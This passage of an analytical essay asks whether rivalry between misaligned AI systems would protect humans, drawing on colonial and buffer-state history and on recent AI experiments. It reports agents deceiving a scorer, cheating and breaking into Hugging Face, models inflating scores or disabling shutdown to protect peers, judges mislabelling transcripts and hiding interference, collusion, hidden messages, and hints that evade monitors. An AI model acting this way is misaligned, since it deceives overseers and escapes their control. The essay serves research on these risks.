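Hanson expects that a law that keeps the peace among strong parties will also protect weak ones. Kokotajlo thinks colonial history counts against this. In a comment repeated in *Why not wait on AI risk*, an online discussion of Hanson's views, he points out that European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided up Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American who tells his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the Europeans' balance of power. Kokotajlo writes that this man "would have been disastrously wrong". Ruthenis also uses colonial powers as an example in his argument about fast communication.

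In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. In North America, by contrast, Britain and France fought several wars, and both recruited native allies. Native nations around the Great Lakes could bargain with each side while both remained. After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, the British commander cut back the gifts and gunpowder that these nations had come to expect, and partly because of this, several of them went to war in 1763. The rivalry had given the native nations some influence, but they lost much of it when Britain won.

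### Four weaker parties

In 1772 Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Frederick the Great of Prussia proposed that all three powers take Polish land instead of fighting each other, and Poland lost almost a third of its territory. In 1790 Prussia wanted an ally against its rivals and promised to defend Poland if anyone attacked it. Two years later Russia invaded, with the support of some Polish nobles. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more of the country. After a Polish uprising, the three powers took the rest in 1795.

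Critics who doubt that misaligned AI systems would keep humans as a check expect the systems to do something close to this. The three powers managed it without any special way of trusting each other. Each took land next to its own and could defend it with its own army. They remained rivals after the partition. Austria and Prussia fought each other in 1866, and Russia fought both Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, but Poland had disappeared as a state long before either war.

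Belgium did better for a long time. It broke away from the Netherlands in 1830 and needed protection from all its neighbours, while Britain wanted to keep other great powers away from the coast opposite its own. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain made a treaty with each, promising to join the fight against whichever violated Belgian neutrality, and both armies stayed out of Belgium.

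In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium despite the guarantee because it wanted a quick route into France. Britain declared war the same day, but German troops occupied most of Belgium for four years. The guarantee resembled the kind of law Grace describes, in which the strong promise to side with any victim. It lasted 75 years and failed when one power decided a fast victory was worth making another enemy. Belgium regained its independence because Germany lost the war. If an AI system overran humans to reach a rival, and then won, nobody would be left to restore them.

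Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. Britain in particular preferred not to have the French as direct neighbours. In 1893 French gunboats forced Siam to give up its lands east of the Mekong river. Three years later Britain and France each promised not to send troops into the country's central river basin without the other's consent. Siam had no part in this agreement, which left its outer provinces unprotected. It gave up more land to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, but it never became a colony.

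Of the four cases, Siam best supports the check claim, because two powers that cared little about the Siamese still had a reason to leave them a state. But the powers needed only enough of Siam to keep themselves apart. AI systems A and B might likewise spare the humans who are useful as a barrier and take what belongs to the rest. Siam's government also helped preserve the state by reorganising the army, the courts and the administration along European lines, which gave the two powers fewer excuses to intervene.

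The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico were an independent people whose land the Aztec empire had surrounded and cut off from trade. They fought the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, and then joined him. Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards at first, and native allies made up about 98% of the army he led against the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans later said he had promised them freedom from tribute and a share of the conquests.

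Spain honoured this only in part, but it let the Tlaxcalans keep their own local government and gave them privileges that most other native peoples lacked. One reason may be that they were still useful. As soon as the Aztecs had lost, Cortés used native armies against neighbouring peoples. But the Tlaxcalans still became Spanish subjects, and most of them died in epidemics of diseases that the Spaniards had unintentionally brought. A loyal AI ally could also do great harm to humans by accident, for example if its factories poisoned the air.

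In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo treats these conquests as a guide to how AI might take over. On that reading, the Tlaxcalans' alliance with Cortés is a warning. They used him to defeat the Aztecs, but his few hundred men could never have won without them. If humans lend A their armies and power stations to defeat B, they may be giving A the help it needs to rule them as well.

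Kokotajlo expects AI factions to have human supporters for a time. But he thinks lying persuasively would soon be the best way to win them, so an AI system that made honest offers would be at a disadvantage. He also thinks human allies could become a burden in a war between AI systems earlier than people expect, because a system that didn't have to worry about killing humans could fight more freely. Cortés, by contrast, could not replace his allies with machines.

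### How often buffer states die

Either side of the debate can pick cases that suit it. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) instead examines which states survived and which did not. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist.

Fazal studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals, using event history analysis. This statistical method follows each state over time and estimates what changes its risk of dying. She found that buffer states were more likely to die than other states. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance doesn't measure how large the difference is.

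Her explanation is a commitment problem between the rivals. Each might be content to leave the buffer alone if the other did too, but neither can credibly promise to do so. For example, suppose A would gain 10 from controlling the land between them, lose 15 in conquering it, and lose 20 if B took it. A would then lose 5 overall by invading, so it would rather leave the land alone. But if A thinks B is more than 25% likely to invade first, its expected loss from waiting is more than 5, so it does better to invade. B can reason the same way, and each has more reason to expect an invasion if it knows the other fears one.

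According to the check claim, mistrust between AI systems protects humans, because A won't help remove them if it expects B to attack it afterwards. In Fazal's account, mistrust between rivals destroys the buffer. These can both be true, depending on why the weaker party matters to its rivals. If A values humans for the help they could give it later, it has a reason to keep them independent. If they occupy something that would help whoever seized it, such as land or data centres, A has a reason to seize it before B does. Both apply to humans, so rivalry between AI systems could protect and endanger them at the same time.

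However, Fazal compared buffers with all other states, many of which had no powerful neighbour that wanted their land. Her result suggests that living between two rivals is more dangerous than living elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether a weak state is worse off between two rivals than next to a single great power with no rival. Humans facing misaligned AI may have to choose between those two situations. Siam, for example, might have lost everything to France if Britain had not been there.

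In *State Death*, Fazal recognises rare exceptions in which something limits the neighbours' resources or changes their incentives. Britain's threat to both sides in 1870, for example, changed their incentives. For humans, the equivalent would be a strong third party that wanted them to stay independent, or a way to ensure that an invader would lose more than it could gain.

The violent death of states has almost stopped since 1945. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States imposed on the rest of the world. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for instance, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Kuwait's oil gave the coalition another reason to act, and nuclear weapons may have contributed to the decline in conquest. The size of the decline depends partly on how a state is defined. Lemke, in *How States Die*, proposes a different definition and counts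 Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a death.

The period since 1945 supports Hanson's view better than the colonial era does. Many countries that could not have resisted a powerful neighbour for a week have survived for decades. But Fazal attributes their survival to the strongest state, which had its own reasons to oppose conquest and enough power to punish it. Among misaligned AI systems, humans would need the strongest one, or a majority of the others, to have similar reasons. The norm against conquest also covers weak states because it covers all states, and AI systems could have an equally firm norm against conquering each other that didn't cover humans.

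### Monkeys that tolerate wolves

Examples from nature tend to be more cheerful. Geladas, large grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let Ethiopian wolves walk among them even though their young would be easy prey. According to a hopeful account that circulates among people who write about AI, the wolves protect the monkeys from other predators and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents.

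The field research supports only half of this. Venkataraman, Kerby and colleagues (2015), in *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents*, watched wolves hunt with and without gelada monkeys nearby. The wolves caught a rodent in 16 of 24 attempts (67%) when they were among geladas, compared with 15 of 61 (25%) when they were alone. They didn't catch more rodents per hour, so the main benefit may be that they wasted less energy on failed attempts. The sample was small, with less than three hours of hunting among geladas.

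The researchers found no discernible harm or benefit to the monkeys. They say the wolves gain from the relationship while the monkeys are unaffected, or perhaps slightly worse off. They found no evidence that the wolves protected the monkeys from anything.

The wolves do show restraint, though. In more than eight years, researchers at the site recorded only one attack, in which a wolf seized a young gelada. Dozens of monkeys, most of them adult males, chased the wolf until it dropped the young gelada unharmed. An adult male gelada weighs about 19 kilograms, as much as the largest wolves, so a wolf that attacks risks injury. It also risks losing a good place to hunt. Domestic dogs in the same area, by contrast, hunted geladas in packs of up to three and killed three monkeys in ten encounters.

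A powerful animal can therefore leave a weaker one alone, even without goodwill, because it would lose more than it gained by attacking. That supports the idea that humans could survive beside an indifferent AI system. But the wolves don't need the monkeys' help against other wolves, so the example doesn't show whether humans would be useful as a check. It also depends on the monkeys being able to fight back and on wolves being unable to build a better way to flush out rodents.

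### What carries over to AI

AI systems might be able to read each other's minds, copy themselves to watch each other, or merge into a single system that wants what both of them wanted. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland without these abilities, so AI systems may not need them to divide what humans have. The abilities would matter more where a deal requires trust, as it does when one of two systems would be defenceless after humans had gone.

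Better ways of making promises could also help humans. In the example of the buffer, A invades only because it fears that B will invade first. If each could verify that the other meant to stay out, both would leave the land alone. They could also agree to conquer it together and take half each, but if the conquest used up resources worth 15 in total, each would spend 7.5 to gain land worth 5. If AI progress reduced the total to 6, each would spend 3 and come out ahead by 2. So better ways of making promises would protect humans only as long as conquering them took more resources than it gained.

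Agreements between AI systems may be harder to enforce because the systems can copy themselves. A king who broke a treaty had a capital city that his enemies could march on. An AI system could hide copies of itself around the world before breaking an agreement, which would make it difficult to punish. A therefore has a reason to be wary of B that Prussia didn't have with Russia, and humans who can search buildings and inspect data centres might then be useful to A for longer.

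The weaker peoples in these cases had advantages that humans may lack. The Tlaxcalans could fight beside the Spaniards and work for them afterwards. When Poland ceased to exist as a state, most Poles lived on as subjects because their new rulers wanted farmers, soldiers and taxpayers. Poland regained its independence in 1918. An AI system with robots might have no use for humans in any of these roles, so losing political power could be much more dangerous for humans than it was for the Poles.

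Siam could also learn from the powers that threatened it. Kokotajlo invented a country, Atlantis, to show what might happen to one that could not. Atlantis is an island with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs so steep that no army can land unless the inhabitants allow it. European traders arrive in 1500. The Atlanteans buy their goods and hire them as servants and craftsmen, but Atlantean religion forbids learning any foreign language or understanding how European technology works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though the Europeans came by invitation and began as servants.

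Kokotajlo was answering another participant, who doubted that AI systems would naturally unite against humans. Kokotajlo had said that humans ganged up on horses, and the participant replied that horses did not build humans, nor did each human start out serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AI systems is a huge advantage, but only if humans use it to give them the right goals or limit what they can do. Atlantis is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely such an outcome is, but it does show a weakness in using Siam as a model for humans, because Siam had decades to study its rivals' methods and could understand them.

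## How present AI systems treat other AI systems

No AI system today is in the position of A or B, but AI systems already work alongside each other and grade each other, and researchers have begun to record whose side they take. If the check claim is right, a misaligned system should side with humans when it fears a rival and gains by doing so. Good evidence would come from systems, preferably built by different companies, that have conflicting goals and some reason to want human help. Cases where copies of one model help each other are poor evidence about rivals. A well-behaved model's developer trained it to be helpful, so its reports of another model's misconduct are poor evidence about what a misaligned model would do.

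### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared server. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

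Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the internal model as the main driver, and says the models had reduced safeguards.

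Many of the agents had a task that nobody could solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. Hundreds then worked together on ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classifier labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, and 21 as interested in helping their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

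Agents sometimes helped each other by volunteering for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, often after other agents had pointed out that the volunteers had little left to lose. One agent agreed to give up a very large remaining budget when others urged it to sacrifice itself. Another dropped a similar experiment shortly before finishing because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

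This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems will turn to humans for protection from each other, but these agents posed no threat to each other. One agent's success did not harm the others, and a method that deceived the scorer would have helped them all. Most were copies of the same model, which made them more like a thousand copies of A than like A and B. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents.

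The incident is better evidence of how quickly AI systems can set up rules among themselves. The agents assigned work, named owners for shared equipment and let each other veto risky steps, though they sometimes ignored the vetoes. On 13 July, one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day at least 19 had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a genuine signature shows only who sent a message, but A already knows who B is and needs to know what B will do once humans are gone.

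### What the other agents did

About 500 agents used the message board and didn't join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. When the attack took off on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board and more than 90% of them joined, so at most 53 did not. The rest of the 500 were active at other times. Before the attack, agents mostly used the board to share ideas for cheating, and sometimes to help each other solve tasks in the intended way.

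Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to some data. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first obeyed, with no human involved. This is the closest the incident came to one AI system acting as a check on another.

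None of the agents alerted humans. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report and didn't look for one, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. Since most of the agents were copies of one model, having many of them was a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

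OpenAI learned about the agents' activity in other ways. In early July, before the attack, their heavy traffic caused an outage and prompted a security investigation. Staff replaced the server and wiped its messages, but agents were communicating again within a day of the restart. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company also plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely. Such measures would let humans catch agents without relying on another agent to report them.

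The lack of alerts is only weak evidence that rewarding informers wouldn't work, because OpenAI hadn't offered these agents a reward or an obvious place to report. A developer could easily provide both and see whether the number of alerts changed.

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so their investigation depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it honestly, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They often caught it making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view. They noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out. Humans who relied on a misaligned AI system to inform on other AI systems would have the same difficulty, and would know less about its goals.

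### Protecting other models from shutdown

Loyalty among AI systems could also show up when one of them has to decide whether another is shut down. Potter and colleagues tested this in 2026, and *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an independent replication. In one scenario, a model scores 20 pieces of another agent's work, knowing that a low total will lead to that agent's shutdown. The work deserves a low total. The model also has a record of how well the two have worked together, which gives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In this and other scenarios, the model can protect the agent by inflating the score, switching off the shutdown mechanism, or moving the agent's files to a safer server.

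The replication covered GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 50 runs per model in each condition. The models favoured their colleagues even when trust was low, and more so when it was high. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different figures when it reran that model.

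The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI agent, with no significant difference. They therefore seem lenient towards colleagues in general rather than especially loyal to other AI systems. This is reassuring, but with only 50 runs on each side and rates near one-half, the comparisons would usually miss a real difference of 15 percentage points.

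The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems protect each other more as they become more capable, as critics of the check claim might expect. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), larger models protected other AI systems less, possibly because they are better at recognising tests, though the decline was uneven. More time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash protect other systems more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often. At least in Kimi K2.5, the behaviour wasn't simply a misunderstanding. In 99% of the transcripts where that model misbehaved, its reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification.

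*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports an experiment on how the presence of another AI system affects a model's behaviour when the model's own survival is at stake. It covered four models from different developers: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. When the scenario included another AI system, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. The threat of shutdown may therefore be a less effective way for humans to control an AI system when another one is present. But most of these models are old, and a model that tries harder to save itself hasn't necessarily sided with the other system.

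In none of these scenarios did a model gain anything from the other agent's shutdown. The colleague with a trust score of 2.1 was the closest to a rival, and it did get less protection, but it was unpleasant to the model and didn't compete with it for space in a data centre. A more revealing test would promise the model the other agent's computing time and see whether it still inflated that agent's score.

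### Protecting shared values

AI systems also grade each other for training, which gives them some influence over what later systems are like. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether AI systems would misuse this influence. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance or with an experiment designed to distress other AI models. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, so the correct answer was "no". The judge also learned that developers would use transcripts labelled "no" to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

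Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that a false answer would discourage refusals, the rate for the Claude model Mythos Preview fell from 86% to 17%. The transcripts were the same, so the expected effect on training must have influenced its answers. Some judges' reasoning also mentioned protecting future versions of themselves.

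These judges tried to influence a successor's values through its training, which CoCo-Q, the system in Redwood Research's fictional example, thought too difficult. They could attempt this by mislabeling another model's transcript, without a plan for aligning a new system. The researchers didn't train any models with these labels, so it is unknown whether the labels would have preserved the values.

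Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold, and they warn against using the results to rank developers. The results therefore don't show that only Claude models protect each other. Every transcript came from a Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether a Claude judge would protect a GPT model that refused for the same reason. The judges may have responded to the refusal and not to which model made it. In that case, they cooperated with the refusing model because they shared its goal, and systems with conflicting goals would not have that reason to cooperate.

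A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer in the required form. This suggests that when humans rely on one AI system to report on another, the report may depend on what the reporting system expects them to do with it, and that a system may lie less often if it can openly decline to report.

In a different scenario, the same researchers told models to help train another system in a way that might remove its ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the human team in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined. Several of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. A model can therefore take another AI system's side and still be honest with humans about it. The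 researchers had searched for situations that would provoke failures, and in 12 of its runs Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test, so these figures don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Refusing and reporting

A system that refuses to join in misconduct may still not report it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents with rewards for collective results and tested them at several stages of training. At every stage, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a false safety report. But the share that also reported the misconduct to a simulated regulator fell from 68% early in training to less than 40%, then returned to 68%.

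In another scenario, at least one agent alerted the evaluations team in 77% of runs at first. That share fell to 20% by step 100 of training and to almost zero from step 150. Even then, the agents' reasoning mentioned alerting the team in nearly every run. In a further test, none of the 2,400 agents took away a human committee's control over them, though most considered it.

These agents left humans in charge but told them less. Rewards for collective results may have taught the agents to value the group's success over raising an alert that could disrupt it, as a shared bonus might teach a company's staff. But reporting to the regulator recovered late in training while reporting to the evaluations team didn't, so such rewards don't seem to reduce every kind of reporting. Because the agents shared rewards, they also had no rivals among their colleagues to report.

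Developers may also have intended a low rate of reporting. OpenAI's published rules, as Lynch and colleagues quote them, forbid its models to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", and give whistleblowing as an example. In the equivalent document for Claude, the preferred responses are to raise concerns or decline to continue. Models don't always follow this guidance. In one run of a simulation, GPT-5.5 discovered that the fictional company founder it worked for had hidden a payment to himself, told the company's lawyer and warned investors. In other runs, it helped him hide the payment.

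Training of this kind makes present models a poor guide to what a misaligned system would do. If GPT-5.5 doesn't report another AI system, it may be following a rule against reporting, and if it does, it may be acting on a sense of right and wrong. A misaligned system would instead inform if the reward and its chance of receiving it were good enough, as in the calculations in "Paying AI systems to inform on each other". The trial in which Claude 3 Opus accepted a deal to stop lying to experimenters did test an offer, but the model had no partner to betray.

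### Collusion and finding partners

Early research on collusion among language models studied markets and hidden messages. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models setting prices for competing sellers soon charged more than the competitive price, without being told to collude. Each seller would like the other's customers, but both gain when both charge more. Their customers lose, much as humans would if two misaligned AI systems made a deal with each other.

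*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another early result, in which AI agents hid messages in innocent-looking text. They sometimes did this without any specific incentive, and even when their instructions forbade it, perhaps because it helped them do their task better. Since collusion can arise without any intention to deceive humans, it is weaker evidence of whether a system sides with humans or with other AI systems.

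An agent that proposes a plot to another agent risks exposure if it picks one that is unwilling. According to *Who Else Is In?* (2026), language-model agents can identify willing partners by dropping vague hints in a public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

This weakens Katja Grace's argument that a plot with many recruits is hard to keep secret. If hints let the plotters avoid unreliable partners and cut each recruit's chance of reporting the plot from 1% to 0.1%, a plot with 300 recruits would have a 74% chance of staying secret instead of 5%. An informer could use the same hints to join a plot and expose it, but humans might struggle to judge ambiguous remarks as evidence.

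### Choosing allies

Games with several players come closer to the situation of A, B and humans. A well-known early case is Cicero, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and find it very hard to win without allies. In 2022 Cicero played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

Cicero's goal was to beat the human players, but it cooperated with them when that helped it win. It could also betray them. In one game, playing France, it agreed with Germany to move against England while promising to protect England. Its record therefore supports both the idea that an AI system will ally with humans it needs and the objection that it will drop them when they are no longer useful. But each game had only one AI system, so Cicero never had to choose between humans and another AI.

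Researchers can also test program equilibrium (see "How AI systems might settle with each other and leave humans out") by letting language models write short programs that read each other before they act. A model that does well in this game understands how such agreements work. But a short program is much easier to read than the neural network that wrote it, so success wouldn't show that A could predict B's behaviour outside the game.

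### A direct test

The coalition game in which humans, A and B have strengths of 3, 4 and 5 is simple enough to run with present models. Two models from different developers could play A and B, and a person could play the weakest side. Under the same rules as before, any majority could expel the rest. Researchers would vary the strengths and, in some games, let B make a binding promise not to attack A later. If all three players cared only about their final share, the results should be as follows.

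| Strengths of weakest player, A and B | Can B bind itself? | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | No | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5 | Yes | A and B expel the weakest player |
| 2, 4, 4 | No | A and B expel the weakest player |
| 1, 4, 6 | No | B expels both of the others |

If A protected the weakest player only in the first row, that would support the claim that AI systems would keep humans as a check. If A protected the person in every row, it would be acting on its training to be helpful or some other goodwill. To separate these motives, researchers could replace the person with a small AI model of the same strength. A should still protect the weakest player if it is guarding against B, but not if it is acting on goodwill toward people.

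Ordinary models would probably treat the contest as a game and play the part they thought the researchers wanted. It would be better to use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Researchers could train A and B to seek computing time for different purposes and let them compete for a real supply of it. Humans could also offer A part of the supply for evidence of a secret agreement with B, and vary the size of the offer and how reliably they honoured it. The models might still recognise the test, and a system that can win a few hours of computing time may behave differently when it could win the world's data centres.

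None of the experiments above includes all of these conditions. The studies of shutdown use models from several developers but give them nothing to compete for. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small test of how six agents in a shared workspace respond to conflicting goals, but all six were copies of one model. Claude 3 Opus received an offer from humans and faced no rival. Cicero's rivals were all human.
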